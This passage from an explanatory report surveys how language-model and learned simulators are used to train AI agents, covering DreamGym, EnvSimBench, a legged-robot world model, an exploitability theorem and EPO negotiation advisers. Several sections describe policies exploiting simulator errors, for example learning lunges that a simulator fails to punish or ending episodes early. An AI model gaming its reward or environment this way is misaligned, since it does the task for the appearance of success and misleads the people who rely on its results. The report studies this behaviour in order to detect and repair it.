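| BFCL-v4 (calling software functions) | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| VitaBench (deliveries, travel and other services) | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| FinMCP-Bench (financial tools) | 41.2 | 16.0 |

Simia's seeds covered airlines and retail, and its model improved only in those two rows. Some of the collapse elsewhere may be due to format, since training on one style of tool request can make a model worse at using others. But the trained model also did worse than the untrained one on the telecom tasks, which belong to the same benchmark as the airline and retail tasks.

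Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran RL with GPT-5 as the simulator, without matching the practice tasks to any test. Across three model sizes and three benchmarks, this training raised the overall score in four of the nine cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Training in their own environments, which run on program code, gave better results than training in the simulator in all nine. Simia's large gains probably depended heavily on seeds that closely resembled the test.

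### DreamGym: a simulator that learns from recorded experience

Simia prompts a general-purpose model to act as the environment, while DreamGym trains a model to do this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, call this trained model the *experience model* and base their main version on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They argue that a policy can learn without a perfectly realistic world, as long as its experience is varied, informative and causally sound. DreamGym's states are therefore short text lists of what matters on a web page, such as links, buttons and tables, rather than the page's code.

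At each step, the experience model receives the task, the history so far, the policy's latest action and a few similar transitions from a store called the *replay buffer*. DreamGym finds these transitions by converting each pair of state and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picking the stored pairs whose numbers are closest to the current pair's. The experience model then writes out its reasoning, the next state and a reward, which is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The buffer starts with real transitions and gradually adds simulated ones, so later simulations build partly on earlier ones.

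To train the experience model, the researchers took recorded trajectories and had a stronger language model explain why each action led to the state that followed. Fine-tuning then minimised

−log P(R* | s, a, H, D) − log P(s′ | s, a, R*, H, D)

where s is the state, a the action, R* the explanation, H the history, D the retrieved transitions and s′ the next state. The first term trains the model to explain what the action will do, and the second to predict the next state from that explanation.

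In one example, the policy must find the message that a programmer named Jack attached to his first code change of April 2023. The policy clicks on the total number of changes. The experience model's reasoning describes this click as "the intended action" and predicts that a list of changes should appear. When the policy opens the first one, the experience model generates the message "Add API migration notes". The policy is practising how to find such messages, so Jack need not have written this one.

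The example also shows that the experience model uses the goal to predict what happens next. If an action looks right, the model tends to simulate a page that rewards it. This does little harm on a website, where the link that looks right usually leads to the right page. But a simulated market with the same tendency would reward the bicycle firm for plans that look sensible, so the firm would not learn which of them fail.

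### Tasks that the policy solves half the time

The experience model also writes new practice tasks, as variations on existing ones. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym runs the policy n times on each and calculates the variance of the rewards:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and r̄ is the average. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, the average is p. A share p of the attempts lies 1 − p above it, and a share 1 − p lies p below it, so

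V = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0 if the policy always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and highest at 50%, where it is 0.25. Bay and Yearick found that GRPO scales its updates by the square root of this value, the standard deviation, so the rule favours the tasks that will change the policy most. As the policy improves, the tasks that it solves half the time get harder, and so do the variations. Chen and colleagues also cap the share of generated tasks so that training still includes the original ones.

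If a task's rewards vary across attempts, DreamGym takes this as a sign that the task is feasible but challenging. Since both the attempts and the rewards come from the experience model, a task that is impossible on any real website can still look feasible.

A more serious problem for strategy is that the variance doesn't separate difficulty from luck. Suppose half of the bicycle firm's plans are sound and succeed 60% of the time, and the other half are poor and succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, so V has its maximum value of 0.25. But 0.24 of this is luck, meaning variation among repeated trials of the same plan (0.6 × 0.4), and only 0.01 comes from the difference between sound and poor plans. DreamGym would rate this task as ideal and generate more like it, although the feedback is almost all noise. A simulator can run each plan many times to measure the two sources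 of variance separately, so that tasks can be selected for the variance between plans. DreamGym can do without this correction because websites are predictable enough.

### Four questions about DreamGym's results

Chen and colleagues tested three small models in three environments. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million products, and ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-sharing site. The researchers trained with both GRPO and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The success rates below are averages over the three models.

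| Training | Real transitions, as reported | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebArena-Lite (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation (SFT) | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then real | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |
| PPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 6.3 |
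| PPO in DreamGym | 0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 11.8 |
| PPO in DreamGym, then real | 5,000 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 12.7 |

The zeros in the table mean that the policy had no contact with the real environment during RL, but the experience model had already learned from 3,600 recorded trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions, roughly half of what the policies trained in the real environment used. The recordings were easy to get, since many came from public sources such as WebShop's archive of human shoppers and the best agents on WebArena's leaderboard. With only 10,000 recorded transitions, a policy trained in DreamGym still solved more than half of the WebShop tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test DreamGym without any recordings.

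The DreamGym paper describes simulated and real training as on par in WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop with GRPO, but in ALFWorld, DreamGym scored lower than real training for every model and both algorithms, by 5.6 points on average. Imitating recorded trajectories worked about as well as DreamGym there.

On WebArena, where real training is impractical, the body of the DreamGym paper reports success rates above 30% for all three models, but the highest figure in the results table it cites is 14.5%, or 24 of the 165 tasks. The version that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published at the machine-learning conference ICLR contains the same sentence and numbers. The abstract states that DreamGym beats all other methods on WebArena by over 30%, which is correct as a relative improvement, so the sentence in the body probably confuses a 30% improvement with a 30% success rate.

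DreamGym still nearly doubled the success rate on WebArena, from about 11 solved tasks to 19. However, training on the real websites was severely handicapped because the researchers could run only four copies at once, some attempts failed to execute, and WebArena's checker misjudged some tasks. Policies trained there with RL did no better than those trained only by imitation. DreamGym also needed only a third to a fifth of the training effort. The result is a good argument for simulation when the real environment is slow and unreliable, but it shows little about how a simulated website compares with a real one that works.

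The most encouraging results come from adding a little real training. The researchers trained policies in DreamGym, then on 5,000 real transitions, one sixteenth of the usual amount. In WebShop and ALFWorld, these policies beat the ones trained only in the real environment in nine of 12 comparisons, and lost the other three by at most 1.2 points. With GRPO in WebShop, the short real phase added almost nine points. Simulated practice apparently taught the policies most of what they needed, and training in the real environment corrected the rest. However, the researchers didn't test a policy that imitated the recorded trajectories directly and then trained on the same 5,000 real transitions. That comparison would show whether the simulator was worth building.

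Chen and colleagues also removed parts of DreamGym one at a time:

| Version | WebShop (%) | WebArena-Lite (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DreamGym | 63.9 | 13.3 |
| Without the replay buffer | 59.2 | 9.7 |
| Without new tasks | 57.3 | 7.3 |
| Without reasoning before each next state | 55.8 | 7.3 |

Every component improved performance. In WebArena-Lite, removing either the reasoning or the new tasks cut the number of solved tasks from 22 to 12, about as many as the best policy trained on the real websites solved. Policies trained in a simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than models fine-tuned on WebArena itself, and the reverse was also true. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers moved policies from websites to household chores, so the skill transferred only between similar environments.

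### How errors grow with the horizon

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves in the real environment when it trains in a simulated one. In words, the real improvement is at least the improvement in simulation, minus a penalty for how far the update moves the policy, minus a penalty for the simulator's errors:

2 · [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any state and action, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The other error, ε_P, is the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states. As before, γ is the discount factor.

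Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both errors are 0.01, which would be remarkably accurate for a simulated market. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 2 × (0.1 + 1.8) = 3.8, while the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The bound can still guarantee some improvement in the real environment if the policy improves a lot in simulation. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 398 and the highest possible return is only 100, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement.

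The penalty for errors in the next state grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that the policy looks ahead. This is a worst case, and DreamGym's own results show that a policy may do much better in practice. But the squared growth explains why a simulator that is good enough for a ten-step shopping task may be useless for a decision whose results arrive after hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues assert that both errors can be very small in practice. Their direct evidence on the simulator's quality is GPT-4o's scores for properties such as consistency and informativeness, which measure neither error.

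### From websites to markets

Later work has used simulations that differ more from real environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained as a simulator, which produced 4,000 practice environments of a type absent from its training. Policies that practised in them gained 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks. Other policies learned to search for information in invented but self-consistent worlds, and the skill carried over to real searches. A policy cannot mistake the facts of an invented world for real ones, which would be a reason for the bicycle firm to use fictional countries and fictional rivals for practice.

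EnvACE, by Xu and colleagues, has no separate simulator. The policy writes both the request to a tool and the tool's response. Task success determines the reward for both its actions and its simulated responses. Nothing directly rewards accuracy, so an overly helpful response can receive as much reward as a realistic one. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 36.7% across all of τ²-Bench, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. This suggests that language models can predict how software behaves well enough for this kind of training to work.

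*Echo* (2026) argues that the simulator's fidelity limits how far methods like DreamGym can go, and proposes learning from the use of real products instead. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulator itself by checking its responses against those of executable programs. This is possible for a booking system, which has a correct response to every request, but not for the reply of a rival's board to a price cut, because no program contains the correct one.

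Much of the method would still work for strategy, including generating new tasks at a suitable difficulty. The recorded experience is much harder to replace. Chen and colleagues found that DreamGym was already competitive when given an archive of 2,000 to 10,000 transitions, but that is about 200 to 1,000 complete episodes, and the final phase in the real environment adds another 500. The bicycle firm has at most a few dozen comparable entries, and it can't run 500 more.

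The final test is even harder to replace. Xu and colleagues found Simia's weakness on telecom tasks by running its model on them and counting the failures. A policy trained to enter simulated markets might have an equally large weakness, but the firm would have no benchmark to reveal it. The firm can learn within weeks how customers in one city respond to a price or whether distributors answer an offer, and use those results to correct the simulator and the policy. It would still have to rely on the simulator to predict the rival's response over the following three years.

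## Simulator errors and the policies that exploit them

The DreamGym experiments left open how often a language model gets the next state wrong. Where a program can compute the right answer, researchers can simply count the errors. *EnvSimBench* does this with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system. For each call, the model receives the complete state and the code that is about to run. It must predict the tool's message to the agent and list every change to the stored data. The benchmark scores the two predictions separately:

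- *Feedback Match* is the share of calls for which the predicted message is identical to the real one.
- *Config Match* is the share for which the predicted changes, applied to the old state, produce exactly the real new state.

On the 100 calls that change nothing, all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Config Match of at least 99%. On the 300 calls that change something, they scored 10% to 23%, which brought their overall scores down to between 32.5% and 42.3%. The near-perfect scores are weak evidence of skill, because a program that always predicted "no change" would get all 100 of those calls right and score 25% overall. Turning on the models' reasoning modes barely helped, raising the best overall score from 42.3% to 43.5%.

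Accuracy falls quickly as the number of changes grows. On a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, Gemini predicted the new state correctly 81% of the time for one change, 39% for two and 5% for five. If each change had an independent 81% chance of being right, accuracy on five changes would be 35%. Part of the reason is that calls with many changes have side effects, such as a new entry in a log. When the models failed on calls with three or more changes, they left out new records in 68% to 79% of the cases that needed them.

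Exact matching is a harsh standard. In one login example, Qwen3.5 found all five changes but failed because its timestamp was off by 34 seconds, an error that would hardly matter to an agent in training. But values generated when the code runs, such as timestamps, appear in only about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. Other errors are serious. Four models rejected three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek's model treated them as duplicates from the same minute, although they were more than 11 days apart, and the other three treated valid latitudes as invalid. The code given to the models contains no such rules, but they followed the conventions of similar software.

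The agent cannot detect many of these errors. For four of the models, the message was correct in 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes, so the agent would continue from a false state without warning. In the bicycle firm's simulated market, a distributor's letter of acceptance might read correctly while the simulator fails to record that the contract forbids the firm from selling through anyone else. The policy would then learn that exclusive contracts have no downside.

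### Fine-tuned simulators and compounding error

Language models simulate an environment much better after training on it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded episodes per environment. They measured how often the models predicted the next state exactly, and whether plans made in the simulation worked in the real environment. For the second test, they replayed an agent's actions from the simulation in the real environment, then divided the success rate by the agent's usual success rate there. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator, with the last column averaged over seven agents.

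| Environment | Next state exactly right (%) | Success kept after replay (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 99.9 | 96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6 | 91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6 | 92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1 | 67 |

ALFWorld is easy to simulate because its rules are few and fixed, and the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed drawers. Even so, the best model given only three examples reached just 77%, so most of the accuracy came from the training data. The 70.6% in TextWorld is a lower bound because the same state can have several correct descriptions.

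One-step accuracy was higher on WebShop than on TextWorld, yet far fewer WebShop plans survived the replay. The simulator could not predict which products a search would return, and a plan to buy a product that doesn't exist fails. Adding a small amount of real data, the search results supplied at the start, raised the share of success that GPT-4o kept from 56% to nearly 100%.

Small error rates add up over an episode. If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step episode has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of containing no errors. At 95% per step, the chance is 8%. Some errors do more harm than others, which this calculation ignores. By the same arithmetic, only 3% of ten-step episodes in TextWorld would match the real text throughout, but most of the plans worked anyway. An error can also make later ones more likely, because each wrong state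 becomes the input for the next prediction.

A simulator's accuracy also depends on which agent is acting in it. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a SciWorld simulator on 4,000 episodes by GPT-4o, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini kept only 49% of its usual success in that simulator. Training on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents instead raised this figure to 81%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 87% to 75%. This matters for training because a new policy takes actions that no expert would, and records of expert play contain little about the results of those actions.

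### ANYmal: a recording without a single fall

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows how badly training can go when policies exploit a simulator's errors. The policies control ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the simulator is another team's Robotic World Model. This neural network takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, which consists of 45 numbers such as speed, tilt and joint angles. It makes 50 predictions per simulated second, and policies train on runs of 100 steps. Walking isn't a strategic task, since it involves no rival, but it let Singh test the policies in a conventional physics simulator and count the falls.

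Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs matched the original's exactly. He then trained it in two ways on the only recording the team had released, 200 seconds of walking in ten episodes. In *teacher forcing*, the network predicts each step from the true previous state. In *rollout training*, it predicts eight steps in a row from its own output. On episodes held out from training, teacher forcing had 10% less error than rollout training one step ahead, but twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368.

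Errors can grow in a simulator trained with teacher forcing because the training never exposes the network to its own mistakes. A small error grew by about 84% per second in simulators trained to predict a single step, but shrank by about 35% per second in those trained on eight-step rollouts. A developer who checks only the next step would therefore choose the simulator whose errors grow.

Singh next trained walking policies inside three of his rollout-trained simulators and ran each policy for 80 episodes in the physics model, where every episode ended in a fall. A policy trained in the original team's released simulator fell in 10% of its episodes, and in a later test, policies from that simulator fell in 37%. Yet the failed policies had scored higher in training, with simulated returns between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the policy that could walk.

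The robot doesn't fall in any of the 10,000 recorded states, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no example to learn from. At most 0.2% of the failed policies' simulated episodes ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

Reinforcement learning trained policies to exploit this gap. Suppose a policy tries a lunge that briefly matches the requested speed but would tip over a real robot. In the physics model, the fall ends the episode and the policy loses all later reward. The learned simulator keeps the robot upright and continues to give reward, so training makes the lunge more likely. The failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the original team's policy. Tests on held-out recordings could not reveal the problem because those recordings also contain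 only good walking.

The missing falls are probably only part of the explanation. The released simulator also failed to predict any of the eight falls of its own policy that Singh checked, yet that policy stayed much closer to familiar states. The released simulator, unlike the three rebuilt ones, had an uncertainty penalty, and its developers had trained it on far more data than they published.

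Singh also tried to improve the training data. He generated 6 million steps in the physics model, a quarter of them from policies that mostly walked badly or not at all, and trained new simulators from scratch. One predicted the physics better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the original team's reliable policy inside it, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released simulator. This is weak evidence that better data doesn't help, because Singh later found that he had scaled the data badly and trained for only a fraction of one pass over it.

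Singh got a similar result in a more careful experiment, fine-tuning the released simulator on physics data and testing 18 versions of it. All 18 predicted the next step and the next eight steps better than the original, but 13 produced policies that couldn't walk properly. Running the reliable policy inside each version was a much better check than prediction accuracy. Its results had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the policies trained in each version, though the correlation may partly reflect how far each version had moved from the original simulator. The experiment also covered only one robot with one gait on flat ground, in a physics model Singh built by hand.

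A strategic version of this check would run a well-documented decision through the simulator. If an entrant goes bankrupt in the simulation with a strategy that worked in reality, the simulator is probably wrong. But the firm has few such cases, and any one success may have been luck.

### Ranking two plans the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives simulator exploitation a precise definition. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the simulator. The pair of environments is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

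J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order. The definition does not depend on the predictions' average accuracy, and a small example shows why that is sensible.

Suppose the bicycle firm can expand city by city for a reward of 0.5 a year, or undercut its rival everywhere for 0.8 a year. Undercutting carries a 10% risk each year that the rival's response ruins the firm, after which it earns nothing. The simulator puts this risk at 2% and is otherwise perfect. A plan with yearly reward r and yearly risk of ruin q is worth r + γ(1 − q) times its own value, so its value is

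r / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.9, this gives:

| Plan | Real risk | Real value | Simulated risk | Simulated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand city by city | 0% | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| Undercut everywhere | 10% | 4.2 | 2% | 6.8 |

A policy trained in this simulator will undercut, although the other plan is better. The ranking of the two plans reverses when the risk passes 6.7%, so an error of a few percentage points is enough to make the worse plan look better. Yet the simulator would do very well on a test with historical data. If firms undercut their rivals in only 5% of the recorded years, its predicted risks would be off by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

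There is a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that records covering seven years of undercutting include no ruined firm. A simulator trained on such records would put the risk of ruin at zero and the plan's value at 8.0. Like Singh's robot, whose policy was trained without any falls, the firm would then have a policy trained without any example of failure.

The paper's main theorem shows that such reversals are almost unavoidable. It has three conditions:

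- Neither environment gives every policy the same value.
- The two environments do not rank all the policies identically.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities.

If these conditions hold, a reversed pair exists. The proof compares how small adjustments to a policy change its real and simulated values. If the best direction of adjustment were always the same for both values, the two environments would rank all policies identically, which the second condition rules out. The directions must therefore differ for some policy, and some adjustment to that policy raises its simulated value and lowers its real one. The policies before and after that adjustment are a reversed pair.

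Restricting the firm to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It doesn't apply to a short list of fixed plans, but the paper found no general condition that makes such a list safe. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether training will find it. Ranking two nearly identical policies in the wrong order would cost the firm almost nothing. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions and a policy that sees the full state, but the bicycle firm doesn't see the full state.

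To separate harmless reversals from costly ones, the paper calls a pair of environments ε-exploitable if the two policies differ by more than ε in both, in opposite directions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the simulator's worst-case error in predicting the next state, written ε_P in DreamGym's bound. With ε = 1, which allows a reversal worth one step's maximum reward, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and 0.01% gives 101 steps. As in DreamGym's bound, looking about ten times as far ahead requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

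If the bicycle firm makes monthly decisions with an effective horizon of three years, the guarantee requires a simulator error below about 0.08% for every action in every situation, including price wars that have never happened. No simulated market will be nearly that accurate, so the firm has no guarantee, but its simulator may still correctly rank the plans that matter.

### Short rollouts and pessimism

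The simplest precaution is to keep simulated runs short, so that errors have little time to grow. Developers can start each run from a recorded real state and stop after a few steps. Li, Wang and colleagues tested an extreme version in WebShop, where a purchase is final. Before buying, the agent used the simulator to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if the prediction was failure. With at most two checks per episode, all seven agents did better, and GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4%. Allowing more checks did not always help.

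Strategy is harder because the important consequences come late. In the example above, lowering γ to 0.75 shortens the effective horizon from ten years to four. Expanding city by city is then worth 2.0, while undercutting is worth 2.5 in reality and 3.0 in the simulator. The two strategies now rank in the same order in reality and in the simulator, but only because the lower γ gives little weight to most of the years the firm would lose to ruin. The firm would still choose to undercut, which is still a mistake over the longer horizon. A short rollout can avoid this if a learned evaluator estimates the value of the later years, but that estimate has to include the risk of ruin.

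Regularly correcting a simulator with real data can also stop errors from growing. Singh looked for a signal that would warn when a simulation had gone wrong, and found none that worked. A score for physically inconsistent motion detected errors about as well as chance. Resetting the simulator to the true state whenever this score was high left 10% more error than the same number of resets on a fixed schedule. This is a reason for the firm to enter real sales figures every month instead of waiting until the simulation looks odd.

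A more ambitious approach penalises the policy for going where the simulator is unreliable. Developers train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task, and subtract the disagreement between their predictions from the reward. They assume the predictions will agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce. The original ANYmal team used five predictors in this way.

Singh found that the disagreement among the five predictors ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error after 100 steps, but was much too small. The true outcome should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, but did so only 4.6% of the time. Correcting this would have required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 at the hundredth, which no single penalty weight can do. One cause is that the predictors share 89% of their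 parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

When Singh added five predictors to his own simulator, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, the penalty for disagreement among the predictors outweighed the reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode after a single step. A pessimistic market simulator could similarly train the bicycle firm's policy to avoid unfamiliar strategies. But if none of the seven recorded years of undercutting ended in ruin, every network in the ensemble might learn that undercutting is safe, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

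### Training the simulator against the policy

Instead of keeping the policy away from the simulator's errors, developers can use a policy to find them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game between a simulator M̂ and an adversarial policy π:

min over M̂, max over π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where V_π(M) is the policy's value in the real environment M. The adversary looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the simulator learns to close that gap. In the bicycle example, the adversary would choose undercutting, where the gap is 2.6, over expanding city by city, where it is zero.

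Searching all policies for the largest value gap is impractical, so Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary RL problem, the *Error-MDP*. It has the real environment's states, actions and transitions, but the reward for each step is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the largest value gap is at most a constant times the highest return in the Error-MDP. A policy trained to maximize this return will therefore visit the states where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, and its experience there becomes new training data.

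In tests on five simulated control tasks, this method reduced the error in sensitive regions, such as the moment a foot hits the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On the simplest task, a pendulum, this improvement came with a loss of overall accuracy, as the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076. Dann and colleagues also trained new policies for four tasks entirely inside the learned simulators. All four did nearly as well as possible in the target environment, while a standard method that collected its data by pursuing reward failed on three.

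This is the strongest evidence that developers can repair exploitable simulators. But each simulator learned from a million steps in the target environment, and the method deliberately collects them where predictions are worst. To do the same, the bicycle firm would have to start real price wars and see how they end. It could more cheaply use the adversary to list the assumptions a plan depends on most, then look for relevant historical cases or ask industry experts about them.

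### Environments written as code

Writing the environment as program code avoids many of the errors that *EnvSimBench* found. A database correctly applies all five changes that a login makes, including the timestamp, and still has them a hundred steps later. Writing these programs used to take too much work, but Wang and colleagues had language models write 1,000 environments with a pipeline called *Agent World Model*. Training in these coded environments gave better results than training in ones simulated by GPT-5.

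The pipeline starts from the names of 100 popular websites and generates 1,000 scenarios, such as shops, travel services and financial tools. For each scenario, a language model writes ten tasks, then a database to support them, sample records, and the tools an agent uses to read and change the data. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. The pipeline runs the generated code and returns any error message to the model, which has up to five attempts to fix the code. With GPT-5, 100 environments cost about $57 to generate.

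The pipeline tolerates errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage, so some environments contain bugs that a policy could exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore use both code and a language model to decide the reward. The code compares the database before and after each episode, and the language model considers this comparison together with the agent's actions. It can conclude that the agent failed or that the environment did. Bugs in code are easier to fix than a neural network's errors, because an engineer can reproduce them, then find and correct the faulty line.

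But code can run correctly and still be unrealistic. A market simulator written as code would keep flawless accounts but could still put the risk of ruin at 2%, and the policy would then learn to undercut, as before. Because that number is visible in the code, the firm's managers can question it, try 5% and 10% instead, and see when the recommended plan changes. They can't do this as easily with the rival's reply to an offer, which consists of words and depends on what the rival's managers want and believe.

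## Negotiation against simulated counterparts

To practise bargaining with a distributor, the bicycle firm's policy needs a simulator that responds as the distributor would. Researchers use a language model as the simulator. A second language model can judge the conversation or, if the two sides are negotiating only over price, a formula can calculate each side's gain.

### EPO: a strategy adviser for an unchanged agent

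*EPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A dialogue agent, usually GPT-4o, writes the messages, and a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, is trained to advise it. Before each message, the adviser reads the agent's goal, the conversation so far and its earlier advice, then suggests a strategy of at most ten words, such as appealing to empathy with a personal story. The agent can ignore the suggestion. Because only the adviser is trained, the agent keeps its general language skills, and the adviser can work with closed models that outsiders can't train.

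The main test comes from *SOTOPIA* (2023), a collection of social tasks that include negotiation, persuasion and competition. Each task gives two characters a situation, profiles and private goals. After the conversation, a language model rates each character on seven dimensions: goal completion, believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, relationships, social rules and material benefit. Goal completion, scored from 0 to 10, is the most important.

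Researchers have checked this kind of judge against human ratings. The SOTOPIA researchers screened 235 online workers, accepted the 43 who agreed well enough with reference ratings, and had two of them rate each conversation. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), the follow-up that supplied EPO's training scenarios, GPT-4's goal scores correlated with human ratings at 0.86 when GPT-4 was the speaker and at 0.76 when the speaker was Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. The judge's scores for finished conversations are therefore roughly what a person would give, but that doesn't mean a person in the conversation would have agreed to the same terms.

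### Scoring the steps

A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a trajectory, whereas an outcome reward scores only the final result. EPO prompts GPT-4o to act as the process reward model. GPT-4o receives the whole conversation, the adviser's suggestions and the final goal score, and lists the suggestions that were critical to the result. Those suggestions get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Judging a move is easier once the result is known, but knowing the result can also lead the judge to credit suggestions that preceded a good outcome without contributing to it.

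The return at each turn is the discounted sum of the rewards from then on, with γ = 0.99. Dividing by the largest return in the same conversation gives the advantage. Suppose a conversation has five turns and GPT-4o marks the second and fourth suggestions as critical:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Return | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
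| Advantage | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |

The opening suggestion gets almost full credit although GPT-4o did not mark it as critical, while the fourth suggestion, which is critical, gets half. Because γ is close to 1, the advantage is mostly a count of the critical suggestions still to come. It is never negative, so training doesn't directly discourage bad advice as GRPO would. Advantages are scaled separately for each conversation, so a negotiation that went badly can affect the adviser's training as much as one that went well, provided GPT-4o marks at least one suggestion in it as critical.

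In the last stage, self-play, copies of the adviser guide both sides of new conversations. GPT-4o rates the suggestions, the adviser trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The gains shrink after the fifth round. The table shows the scores with GPT-4o playing both characters. The hard tasks are a subset of 50.

| Adviser | Goal, hard tasks | Goal, all tasks | Average of seven dimensions, hard tasks |
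| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.27 | 8.16 | 3.42 |
| Untrained | 6.50 | 8.11 | 3.45 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 6.76 | 8.28 | 3.42 |
| RL, final goal score only | 6.95 | 8.50 | not reported |
| RL with process rewards | 7.20 | 8.58 | 3.58 |
| RL with process rewards and self-play | 7.78 | 8.84 | 3.58 |

Self-play contributed more than process rewards, which score the steps and added 0.25 points on the hard tasks and 0.08 overall. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the benefit of process rewards could be noise.

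The last column suggests that improving the goal scores lowered scores on other dimensions. Between the first row and the last, goal completion rose by 1.51 points, but the average of the seven dimensions rose by only 0.16, or 1.12 points in total. The other six dimensions must therefore have lost about 0.4 points combined.

A bigger problem for the bicycle firm is that both characters had the adviser. When only one GPT-4o agent had the trained adviser, it did worse than its partner, especially in competitive tasks such as negotiations. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the partner could infer the strategies from the conversation and exploit them. The average was highest when both sides had the adviser. Like Diplomacy agents that cooperate well only with their own copies, the adviser had learned to improve results for a pair. A firm that used it alone might reach better agreements, but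 with most of the benefit going to the distributor.

This pipeline uses no real negotiations. GPT-4o marked the steps during training, and in the test it generated the dialogue for both sides and gave the final scores.

### A bargain with exact payoffs

Suppose the firm can supply a helmet for 60 and a distributor would pay up to 100. At a price of 75, the firm gains 15 and the distributor 25. The total gain, called the *surplus*, is 40. The firm gets 37.5% of it and the distributor 62.5%, which can be calculated without judging the conversation.

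In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a simulator around this calculation. Each side knows only its own limit, and in about 35% of bargains the buyer's limit is below the seller's cost, so the right result is no deal. Agents can write freely but must make and accept offers through separate commands, so the agreed price is clear. The products and price ranges come from 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings, and the private limits are drawn at random based on those prices. The simulator doesn't use real data on how people bargain.

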